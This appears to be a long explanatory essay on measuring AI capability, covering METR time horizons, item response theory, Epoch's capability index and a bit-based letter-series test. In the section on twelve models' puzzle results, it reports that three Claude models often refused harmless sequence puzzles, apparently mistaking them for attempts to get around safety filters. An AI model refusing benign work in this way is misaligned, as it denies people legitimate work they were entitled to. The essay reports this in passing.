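The half-life h is also the 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. If it has to do two one-hour tasks in a row, it completes both a quarter of the time, the same rate as for a single two-hour task. These two rates match for every agent, whatever its half-life. Joining tasks therefore adds their difficulties, as Campbell required of lengths and weights, and a two-hour task is twice as difficult as a one-hour task in the sense that it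 is as difficult as two of them in a row.

The model has only one number per agent, so the 50% horizon, h, determines every other horizon. Solving 2^(−t/h) = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of 0.32h, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145h. If Opus 4.6 followed the model exactly, its 50% horizon of 719 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 231 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

Capability and spread also follow. In minutes, the area under the curve is

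Ψ = h/ln 2 = 1.44h

and the first moment M is Ψ². The spread is therefore

S = √(2Ψ² − Ψ²) = Ψ

so it always equals capability. Opus 4.6 would have a spread 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5, and would count as less than half as general, only because it can do longer tasks. On the scale of doublings, the curve keeps its shape and moves to the right as h grows, so every agent has the same spread of 1.85 doublings. Anyone who wants generality to say something separate from capability has a reason to measure it in doublings, even if minutes are the unit in which tasks add.

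This model uses minutes to describe how tasks combine and doublings to describe how far a task is from an agent's horizon, and the two units don't conflict. Taking logarithms of the formula twice turns it into a subtraction, so log-time minus log-half-life determines the success rate.

METR's logistic curve falls more slowly than the constant-hazard curve for very long tasks. If we choose its slope so that the 80% horizon is also 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the two curves agree closely on short tasks. But on tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the constant hazard gives a success rate of 0.1% and the logistic curve gives about 6%. Because a logistic curve in log-time falls so slowly, the area under it, measured in minutes, is infinite if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. The spread is infinite unless the 80% horizon is more than half the 50% horizon. Using the 50%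 horizon as the measure of capability avoids this problem.

The evidence for a constant hazard is mixed. METR reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, as the model predicts, and a single β works well, as it should if all agents have the same spread in doublings. But any other curve with a fixed shape in log-time would also pass both tests. Under a constant hazard, the two horizons should grow by the same factor, but by Lewis's figures, the 50% horizon grew 2.5-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold. The confidence intervals are wide enough that this one mismatch could be due to chance.

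Repeated runs provide a harder test. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. If every run had the same independent risk of failure per minute, the success rate on each of these tasks would be between 40% and 63%, and six runs would all end the same way on only 3% to 7% of tasks, rather than the two thirds or so that METR found. Across all tasks and AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs in 83% of sets either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% predicted by a statistical model in which success depends only on human time and the AI model.

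So most failures near the horizon come from particular tasks that a model can't do, rather than from a constant risk of failing at any minute. Ord's model could still apply to each task with its own hazard, but the overall curve would no longer have a constant hazard. If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22 instead of the 0.32 that a constant hazard gives. The agent tends to fail early on tasks with the one-hour half-life, so the longer tasks it completes are mostly those with the 16-hour half-life.

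Whether minutes add also depends on what counts as one task. METR would call a thousand one-hour mathematics problems a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Under Ord's model, getting all of them right is as difficult as a single thousand-hour task. Minutes would add if a task were made of independent pieces, but METR restricts its suite to work that doesn't split that way, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

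Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Debugging one failing test can't sensibly be divided, but a month-long software project often has parts that different people can do at the same time. If long projects were only bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, and its horizon would no longer mean much. Cotra thinks splitting projects this way probably won't fully work, because dividing up the project might itself take months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which grows more slowly than one person's working time when the parts can be done in parallel.

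### Who was timed

If everyone METR timed had worked twice as fast, every task would be half as long and every horizon would halve. The ratios between horizons would stay the same, and so would the number of doublings between them. An error that scales every time by the same factor therefore makes the absolute horizons wrong but doesn't affect the doubling time.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this on METR's data. Shifting the human times by the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is 1.2 doublings, nearly as much as the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. METR's averages leave out failed attempts, although a person giving up after six hours of work shows that the task is long. Accounting for these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10%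 in every variation.

METR's estimate of the doubling time would be biased if it had timed more able people on harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this. Suppose the longest task took METR's contractors 16 hours but would have taken the people who did the one-minute tasks 32 hours. The range from the shortest task to the longest would be 10.9 doublings for the less able group, but METR would record 9.9, and progress across that range would look about 9% slower than it was. Averaging only the successful attempts can have the same effect even if METR hired equally able people for every task, because those who finish the hardest tasks are likely to be among the most able.

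Human times also depend on whether the people being timed use AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates horizons on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, uses a median AI researcher working without AI as its standard. METR let people use language models on its RE-Bench tasks. Such help shortens the human times and so lowers the AI models' horizons, and it probably doesn't speed up every task by the same factor. As AI tools improve, people may finish a task faster in 2026 than they would have in 2023, so horizons from the two years will be comparable only if METR keeps the old times or holds the permitted tools constant.

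### Where the short tasks meet the long ones

The short SWAA tasks make up roughly the easiest quarter of METR's suite, and most of the rest are from HCAST. Lewis suspects that the HCAST tasks have higher discrimination, so that the same gain in capability raises success on them more sharply. A doubling among the short tasks would then represent a different amount of capability from a doubling among the long ones, and an AI developer making steady progress would seem to speed up on passing from one collection to the other. (Lewis offers this as a possible explanation for the disputed acceleration of 2024.)

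His most striking evidence is that changing every failure by Opus 4.6 on a short task into a success lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%, from 12 hours to 9, even though the model has done better. This can happen because METR fits one straight line, in log-odds against log-time, to both collections. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the line steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task time. If all AI models shared a single β, the edit could hardly have this effect, because one model's results on short tasks would have little influence on the slope.

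Lewis also points out that METR's curves predict more success on short tasks than the AI models have, and that the trend is steeper on HCAST alone. Both observations fit his explanation, although a few faulty short tasks could also cause the first.

His theoretical reason for expecting a difference is less convincing. A long task resembles a chain of short actions that must all succeed, so small differences in reliability grow. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time completes a 50-action chain on 61% of attempts, while an agent at 98% completes it on 36%. But chaining alone doesn't give long tasks a higher discrimination. In Ord's model of such chains, success depends only on the ratio of the task's length to the agent's half-life. Plotted against the logarithm of the half-life, the success curve for a 50-action chain has the same shape as the curve for a single action but lies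 further to the right. The two agents look almost equal on single actions because both are near the top of the single-action curve.

Comparing tasks of the same length from both collections would be a cleaner test. If success rises more steeply with capability on HCAST tasks that take people a few minutes than on SWAA tasks that take them equally long, the difference comes from the collections rather than from task length.

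## Difficulty from the results of AI models

Human working times are expensive to collect, and METR often lacks them for its longest tasks. Item response theory estimates task difficulty and AI model capability together from a table of which models solved which tasks, so it needs no human data.

### Single questions

Suppose model A solves half of a set of equally difficult questions and model B solves 73% of them. Under the Rasch model, B is one logit above A. On a harder set, B solves 27% and model C solves 50%, so C is one logit above B. C is therefore two logits above A, even though A and C answered none of the same questions. The second set is also two logits harder than the first, because B is one logit above the first set and one below the second. Real results never fit the model this exactly, so a program searches for the capabilities and difficulties that make all the observed results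 most probable.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch model to 25 popular benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and other fields. They ran the same 12 language models on 21 of these benchmarks. They chose the models by dividing the range of scores on the public leaderboard Text Arena into ten equal tiers, drawing one model at random from each, and adding one from the top and one from the bottom. The models range from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. Each model attempted every question 4, 8 or 32 times, depending on the benchmark. For the other four benchmarks, which require agents to carry out longer tasks, the researchers used published results of 15 to 66 stronger models.

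They prefer item response theory to a simple failure rate because, they argue, a question's difficulty should depend on how capable the models that fail it are. In the Rasch model it doesn't, provided every model attempts every question equally often. A question that only the four strongest models solve gets the same difficulty as one that four models of mixed strength solve. The questions end up in the order of their failure rates, and the model adds only the spacing. (Multiple-choice questions are a partial exception, because Sun and colleagues add a term for guessing.)

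Their main findings depend on that spacing. They rescale the difficulties on each benchmark to run from 0 for the easiest question to 1 for the hardest. On 10 of the 25 benchmarks, the difficulties would have to move by an average of at least 0.10 to be evenly spread. On eight benchmarks, the widest gap between neighbouring questions is at least 0.10. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the five widest gaps take up half the range. If a model improves only on difficulties inside a gap, its score may not change, however often evaluators repeat the test. Replacing the estimated difficulties with ranks would spread the questions evenly on every benchmark, so these findings would disappear.

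One result supports the estimated distances between difficulties. Sun and colleagues trimmed eight mathematics benchmarks to spread the remaining difficulties more evenly, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while random trimming left it at about 0.90. Random trimming keeps the questions roughly evenly spread by rank, so the estimated distances must have contributed to the improvement. However, 60% of the gain comes from a single benchmark, and another scale that gave more weight to the same thinly covered ranges might do equally well.

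Whether the questions have equal slopes is less clear. On 21 of the 25 benchmarks, the Rasch model scored better than a model with a separate slope for each question, under a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. But 12 AI models with four attempts each provide little information about any one slope, so it would be hard for separate slopes to improve the fit enough to offset the penalty, even if the slopes differed. On the four benchmarks with 32 attempts per AI model and question, separate slopes scored better on three and almost tied on the fourth. Sun and colleagues set those results aside because the fits with separate slopes had technical problems.

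They also found that a model solved the easier of two questions less often than the harder one in 9% to 18% of comparisons on the same four benchmarks. Chance explains some of these reversals, but any that persisted with more attempts would violate single cancellation, the first condition for an additive scale.

To test whether 12 models are enough, Sun and colleagues left out one model at a time and estimated the difficulties again. The new estimates had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the original ones. But each new estimate still used 11 of the same 12 models, so the test can't show how the difficulties would change with a different set. If all 12 were weak at spatial reasoning, every spatial question would be rated as hard until a model trained on spatial puzzles was added.

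### Whole benchmarks

Developers often publish only a model's total score on a benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treat each benchmark as if it were one large question:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using the equation score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. The log-odds of the score are therefore α(C − D), and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

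The slope α reflects how widely a benchmark's task difficulties are spread. If a model solved every task below its capability C and none above it, its score would be the share of tasks easier than C. If the difficulties also followed the bell-shaped logistic distribution, the score would follow the equation exactly, and the standard deviation of the difficulties would be 1.81/α. An agent's spread has the same formula, with the agent's own slope in place of α.

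Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and 13 more on ARC-AGI. The formula gives standard deviations in task difficulty of 23 points for WeirdML and 9 for ARC-AGI. These are upper limits, because models also fail some tasks below their level, which flattens the curve further.

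As in the Rasch model, the zero is arbitrary. Here the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of ambiguous pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now requires the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar scale to adjust AI prices for quality, gives GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

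| AI model | Capability in Ho and colleagues | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.5 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 2.65 | 149.6 |

The ECI values come from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. GPT-5 scores about 2.7 in the first column and 150 in the second, though the model is the same. Its score is 1.46 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in the first column and 1.15 times in the second, so neither ratio is meaningful. Differences between scores are more consistent across the two scales. Between any two neighbouring rows, one old unit corresponds to 20 to 23 ECI points, and this small variation is unsurprising because the two fits use somewhat different data.

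### Data, checks and forecasts

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scores cover about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. The fitted equation's estimate of a score is typically off by about ten percentage points.

The strongest models gained 0.55 units a year. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and repeated the fit 100 times, the median rate was 0.54 and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Using another benchmark to fix the scale's zero and unit made little difference. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report themselves than on others, but a gap that size could be due to chance. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42 units a year. These checks show how much the results depend on the choice of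 data, but they all assume the same logistic curve, so they can't show whether the scale's steps are equal.

Extending the trend gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which Ho and colleagues convert to a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). The forecast has held up so far. At 23 ECI points per unit of capability, the trend would take the frontier from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 161 in June 2026. Epoch AI's *ECI Frontier Trend* gives Claude Fable 5, released that June, a score of 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8). But an index can be forecast accurately even if its steps are unequal.

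### What ten points are worth

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also warns that a single score means nothing by itself, and that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI scores.

In the equation, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale. The factor is 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. On WeirdML, going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59%, while going from 100 to 110 raises it from 2.6% to 5.6%. On ARC-AGI, going from 100 to 110 raises it from 0.007% to 0.06%, a difference too small to detect with a few hundred puzzles. The evidence that the two steps are equal has to come from easier benchmarks, linked by models that were tested on several of them.

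Other scales would fit the results equally well, as with the Rasch model, but Hernández-Orallo cites researchers who consider statements about odds meaningful in themselves. Unequal slopes weaken that defence of the unit, because one unit of capability then doesn't multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. They also mean that two models with the same accuracy can get different capabilities if their errors fall on questions with different slopes, as Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*.

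Epoch's use of the word "impressive" suggests comparing the scale with people's impressions, but the two disagree in the only comparison available. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet many people found the second advance less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the advance feel gradual, or that the early data are too sparse. Another possible explanation is that a unit stands for less capability at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

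### How the curve sets the distances

On the logistic curve, the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are each about one logit. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. There, the same steps are 23, 15 and 7 percentage points, so the last is less than a third as long as the first. The logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line 86.8%, a difference too small to favor either.

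The choice of curve has a limited effect because a model near the top of one benchmark is often in the middle of a harder one, where the two curves nearly agree. Lewis considers the choice a minor problem that changes the gaps between neighbouring models more than the overall picture. It matters most for the strongest models, because there are few harder benchmarks to test them on.

A gradual change in the size of the unit would be more serious, and it might not be visible in the data. Suppose we double the length of the scale above some point, as in the example based on Lord's finding. Benchmarks entirely above the point then have half the slope, but their curves are still logistic. The stretch is visible only in benchmarks that span the point, because their curves now rise more slowly above it than below it. But for a benchmark centred on the point, an ordinary logistic curve stays within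 about five percentage points of the bent one, which is half the typical error of the fit. With only about 35 scores per benchmark, the bend would be easy to miss.

Benchmark curves should differ in shape, so a visible bend would not by itself count against the scale. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. Errors in the answer key keep even a perfect model below 100%. A benchmark with an easy half and a hard half has a flat stretch in the middle of its curve. If the method drops the assumption of a common shape, it becomes something like Mokken scaling and gives only an order.

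### Links between old and new benchmarks

A direct link between two benchmarks can be weak. In Epoch's data on three mathematics benchmarks, only five models have scores on both GSM8K (school word problems) and OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems). All five solved at least 82% of GSM8K and at most 7% of OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-4 scored 92% and 1%. Under the logistic curve, a rise from 1% to 7% implies as large a gain in capability as a rise from 27% to 73%, although it may come from only a few questions. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty help connect the two, but each of those links has its own errors.

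The link also depends on how evaluators add new results. Epoch AI refits all the data each time, so a model's score can change when someone tests other models. *The Price of Intelligence* keeps older benchmarks' values fixed so that sparse new data can't distort the scale that connects the two periods. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) relies on models that evaluators tested in several periods, such as GPT-4o, which has 17 results from 2024 to 2026.

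Benchmark designers aim their benchmarks at current models, and Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that models haven't yet saturated. Lewis objects that this can hide a change in the speed of progress. If progress slowed while new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of difficulty, models could climb from 20% to 80% on each new benchmark as quickly as before. The slope is meant to correct for this, but estimating it requires models tested on both old and new benchmarks, and the assumption that the curves share a common shape.

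Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The ratio rises to about 2 without the penalty on large values that Ho and colleagues use to stabilise the fit. The newer tasks may really be closer together in difficulty, or the unit may have changed size, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

Education researchers call this problem vertical scaling, which means putting tests for different school years on one scale. Third-graders and fifth-graders can't easily take the same test, so the tests for neighbouring years share some questions. Whether pupils' growth appears to slow down or speed up from year to year can depend on the scaling method. Suppose that, on the questions that third and fourth grade share, the success rate rises from 50% to 69% over the year. On the questions that fourth and fifth grade share,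 it rises from 50% to 62%. The Rasch model turns these gains into 0.80 and 0.49 logits, so growth appears to slow down. But suppose the second set of questions separates strong fourth-graders from weak ones half as sharply as the first. A model that gives each set its own slope then doubles the second gain to 0.98, so growth appears to speed up, although the pupils' answers are the same.

School tests can draw on hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while the index has about 50 benchmarks, each counted as one question, and about 200 models. However, evaluators of AI can give an old model a new test at any time, as long as they still have access to it. Filling in the empty parts of the table this way would strengthen the links considerably.

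### Index values and ranks

Lewis replaced each model's ECI value with its rank and found that the two correlate at about 0.97. Charts of AI progress therefore look much the same with ranks as with the index, so their general shape is only weak evidence that the index measures the distances between models correctly.

The correlation of 0.97 mostly shows that the models are spread fairly smoothly along the index, with no large clusters and few extreme values. It does not show that the distances are wrong. Adult heights are measured in centimetres, which are equal units, and they closely follow a normal distribution. Values from a normal distribution have a correlation of 0.977 with their own ranks.

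Ranks would still measure progress poorly, because they depend on how many models companies release. If a developer reached the same capability through a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one, the top rank would rise a hundred times as far. The index at least partly avoids this problem, since adding a model between two others needn't increase the gap between their scores.

### One scale for many skills

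The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than the equation predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that includes images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general score of 160.

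*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Giving each model a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than giving it a general ability alone. The scores were 0.95 and 0.90 respectively, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Item response theory assumes that answers to different questions are uncorrelated once these abilities are accounted for, but some remained correlated. Many of the models are also variants of a few base models, so the data contain less independent information than the number of models suggests.

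Equal steps are harder to define when benchmarks test several abilities. If the easier benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and the harder ones mostly test coding and mathematics, a point near the bottom of the index represents a different mix of skills from a point near the top. Using several scales does not remove the uncertainty. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides capability into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests, but four of its ten runs reached a second solution.

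### Tasks that no model has solved

To rate a new question, Sun and colleagues keep the models' capabilities fixed and look for the difficulty that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. If every attempt fails, raising the difficulty always makes the failures more probable, so the best estimate is infinite.

The main fit avoids infinite values by assuming in advance that difficulties follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For an unsolved question, that assumption and the number of attempts largely determine the estimated difficulty. Suppose one model with a capability of 2 attempts a question and always fails. After 4 failures, the most probable difficulty is 2.0, and after 32 failures it is about 4.0. The results themselves provide only a lower limit. Thirty-two failures suggest a success rate below about 9%, and therefore a difficulty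 above about 4.3. If today's models fail two questions equally often, both get the same rating, even if next year's models will solve one and no model will ever solve the other.

Whole benchmarks have a milder form of the problem. A model that scores 1% has log-odds of −4.6, which fits a slope of 0.2 with a difficulty 23 points above the model's capability, or a slope of 0.1 with a difficulty 46 points above it. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimate becomes reliable only once some models do fairly well on the benchmark.

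Evaluators can time people on tasks that no AI model can do. For tasks that neither people nor AI models have been able to do, evaluators would need a way to calculate the difficulty from the task itself.

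## Difficulty computed from the task itself

A puzzle's author usually knows the solution. If the difficulty of finding the solution depends on the solution, the author can calculate that difficulty before anyone attempts the puzzle, even if no person or AI model can solve it yet. The theory behind these calculations measures difficulty in bits.

### Program length and search effort

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself. No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so finding a program that outputs the data shows only that the complexity is at most that program's length.

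Length alone ignores how long the program takes to run. Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time and takes the program with the lowest total:

Kt = length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

Suppose a solver can recognise the right answer but doesn't know how to find it. It can use universal search, which runs all possible programs side by side and halves a program's share of the computing time for each extra bit of length. A 10-bit program then gets about 1/1,024 of the time. If the program needs 16 steps, it finishes once the solver has spent about 1,024 × 16 = 16,384 steps in total. The base-2 logarithm of 16,384 is 14, which is the program's length (10) plus the logarithm of its running time (4). Kt is therefore the logarithm of the number of steps universal search needs to find a solution, and each additional bit of Kt doubles that number.

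The task may be much easier for a solver that has a better method than trying everything. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives two cases where complexity is a poor guide to difficulty. A long repeating pattern can have high Kolmogorov complexity, yet continuing it may take only enough memory to notice the repetition. A random string also has high complexity, but it is neither an easy puzzle nor a hard one because it has no pattern to find.

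### The original C-test

In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt to build the C-test, in which people continue series of letters generated by programs in a minimal computer language. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) gives the series a, d, g, j a difficulty of 9; the answer is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a difficulty of 12. It alternates between letters in backward order (a, z, y, x) and every second letter in forward order (a, c, e), so the answer is g. People did worse on series with a higher Kt, and their scores correlated with their results on an IQ test.

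The test excluded series with two reasonable continuations. For example, a, b, b, c, c could continue with c, if each letter appears once more than the last, or with d, if every letter after the first appears twice. The 48 people and 12 computer programs in the 2021 study of generality attempted letter series from this test. The people's average normalised generality was 0.45, well above the 0 they would have scored if their success rate were the same at every difficulty. The difficulty calculated without any test-takers was therefore related to what people find hard.

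These difficulties depend on the computer language. Kolmogorov complexities in two general-purpose languages provably differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as the length of a program that translates one language into the other, which may be far longer than the program for a short series. A minimal language also has no built-in knowledge of the world. A program written in it would have to spell out the names of the planets letter by letter, although most people can easily continue a list that starts with Mercury, Venus and Earth.

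### Pricing a solution with a language model

For the test's 2026 successor, Hernández-Orallo replaced the minimal computer with a language model, which he calls the reference machine. The programs are descriptions in English or pseudocode, and the model runs them by reasoning in text. A description's size in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to its wording. A word with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10. The model is given the beginning of the sequence before the description, so the description needs to supply only what those terms don't determine. The number of steps is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model uses.

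As before, a solver that samples descriptions from the model needs about 2³⁰ guesses to find one that takes 30 bits to encode. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) also builds on Levin's search to define a notion of time for general-purpose problem solvers.

One of Hernández-Orallo's puzzles begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and rotates through Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. The shortest description of the whole sequence takes 131.5 bits. Given the first 13 terms and no hint, the reference machine Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, got the stars and days right but returned to "sweet" after the fourth taste, because those terms contain only four tastes. The hint "basic tastes", at 30.8 bits, did not correct this. With the hint "5 basic tastes", at 31.6 bits, the model continued the sequence correctly, using 1,184 tokens. The base-2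 logarithm of 1,184 is 10.2, so the difficulty is 31.6 + 10.2 = 41.8 bits, which corresponds to a search of about four trillion steps.

The other puzzles went through the same process. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast Google model, invented 151 rules and the sequences they generate. In 107 cases, repeated runs of the rule produced the same sequence. Qwen3-14B was then used to measure how many bits it takes to describe rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. A puzzle passed only if every rival took at least 20.6 bits more than the shortest correct rule, which is the number of bits needed for the shortest way to add an exception to a rule. Of the 71 puzzles that passed, Qwen3-14B could continue 51 when given a suitable description or none at all, and these count as certified. A weak model can certify a puzzle that stronger models fail because only the weak model receives the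 description.

The bit counts depend on wording as well as content. "The 5 basic tastes" takes 39.5 bits, nearly 8 more than the same phrase without "The". In another puzzle, "Periodic table of elements" takes 18.1 bits and "periodic symbol x" takes 38.2. Using the description that works with the fewest bits reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a common phrase will still take fewer bits than an equally simple idea that people rarely write down.

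### How twelve models did

Hernández-Orallo gave the certified puzzles to twelve AI models, with three attempts each. The models had to produce the next five terms, and an attempt counted as a success only if all five were right.

| Difficulty in bits | Puzzles | Success rate, all twelve models | Success rate, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
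| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success is −0.79 (95% confidence interval −0.87 to −0.67). Three puzzles had a simpler reading than the intended one. In one, the visible terms matched the nursery rhyme "Mary had a little lamb", so the models continued the rhyme. Removing the few faulty puzzles strengthens the correlation to −0.84.

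Running time contributes almost nothing to this result, because the reference machine could use at most 12,000 tokens, which adds at most 13.6 bits. The number of bits needed to encode the description alone gives a correlation of −0.78, and even the number of characters in the original rule gives −0.68. With the two other reference machines, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning, Kt gives correlations of −0.53 and −0.72, and character counts give clearly weaker ones.

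Three Claude models often refused to answer, perhaps because the sequences looked like attempts to get around their safety filters. Another model then answered for them, which complicates their results. Other models supplied about two fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1. Refusals were more common on harder puzzles, but the correlation stays at −0.79 when the remaining unanswered attempts are excluded.

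A model's capability on this test is the difficulty at which its fitted curve crosses 50%, not the area under the curve. For the ten models that also have an ECI score, the Pearson correlation between capability and ECI is 0.87, with a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.97. The rank correlation is 0.76. A Pearson correlation depends on the spacing of the scores, so the agreement reflects the distances between models as well as their order. But individual models lie up to 26 bits from the fitted line, and ten points with this much scatter are too few to distinguish a straight line from a moderately curved one. Even a perfectly straight line wouldn't show that either scale has equal steps, since both could be distorted in the same way.

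### Beyond the strongest model

The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, has a capability of about 160 bits. Its fitted success rate drops below one third at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest certified puzzle has a difficulty of 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range from 190 to 380 bits a "supraintelligence window", where the test could still measure models much stronger than today's.

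One puzzle in this range, at 303 bits, begins "red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71". The colours are those of snooker balls in order of value. Each number is found by multiplying the term's position by the ball's value, squaring the result, adding up its digits, adding the position, reversing the digits, and halving the result if it is even. Most models continued the colours correctly, but none solved the puzzle in 36 attempts. Qwen3-14B needed the full rule, and seeing 60 terms reduced the number of bits needed to specify that rule by only 12.

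The window contains only ten puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts, which is 20% of the puzzles, with a confidence interval from 3% to 56%. The six strongest models solved the same two puzzles on 61% and 78% of attempts, although the puzzles are rated at 242 and 237 bits. The descriptions of both puzzles spell out whole lists, such as the colours of the rainbow, and further searching found descriptions that take fewer bits. Every rating is an upper limit, because testers try only a few of the possible descriptions. Even for a puzzle rated at 50 bits, Qwen3-14B assigned slightly fewer bits to two hints that it never ran and that would probably have worked.

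### Testing for a ratio scale

Hernández-Orallo describes bits as a ratio scale, "with an absolute zero and fully additive", and tested this by comparing the three reference machines. If all three measure on a ratio scale, a model's capability on one should be a fixed multiple of its capability on another, just as a temperature in degrees Rankine is always 1.8 times the same temperature in kelvins. If converting between machines also required adding a constant, that would suggest an interval scale.

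The table gives the capabilities of five of the twelve models, calculated from the difficulties at which their curves cross two thirds and one third.

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 239 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 151 | 221 | 153 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 140 | 196 | 137 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 121 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 27 | 8 |
| *Hardest certified puzzle* | 380 | 190 | 187 |

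The capabilities of the twelve models have a correlation of at least 0.985 between each pair of machines. Straight lines fitted to the three pairs have intercepts of +7, +1 and −3 bits, and all three confidence intervals include zero. Lines forced through zero explain 98.8%, 97.1% and 97.1% of the variation, about as much as lines with a free intercept, which explain 99.0%, 97.1% and 97.2%. Capabilities are about 1.46 times as large on Qwen3-8B as on Qwen3-14B, and about the same on Phi-4-reasoning as on Qwen3-14B.

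The intercepts depend heavily on two very weak models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-2-7B. These models fail almost everything on any machine's scale, so they keep the fitted lines close to zero. Without them, the correlations fall to between 0.94 and 0.98. The intercepts are still compatible with zero, but their wider intervals also allow larger offsets.

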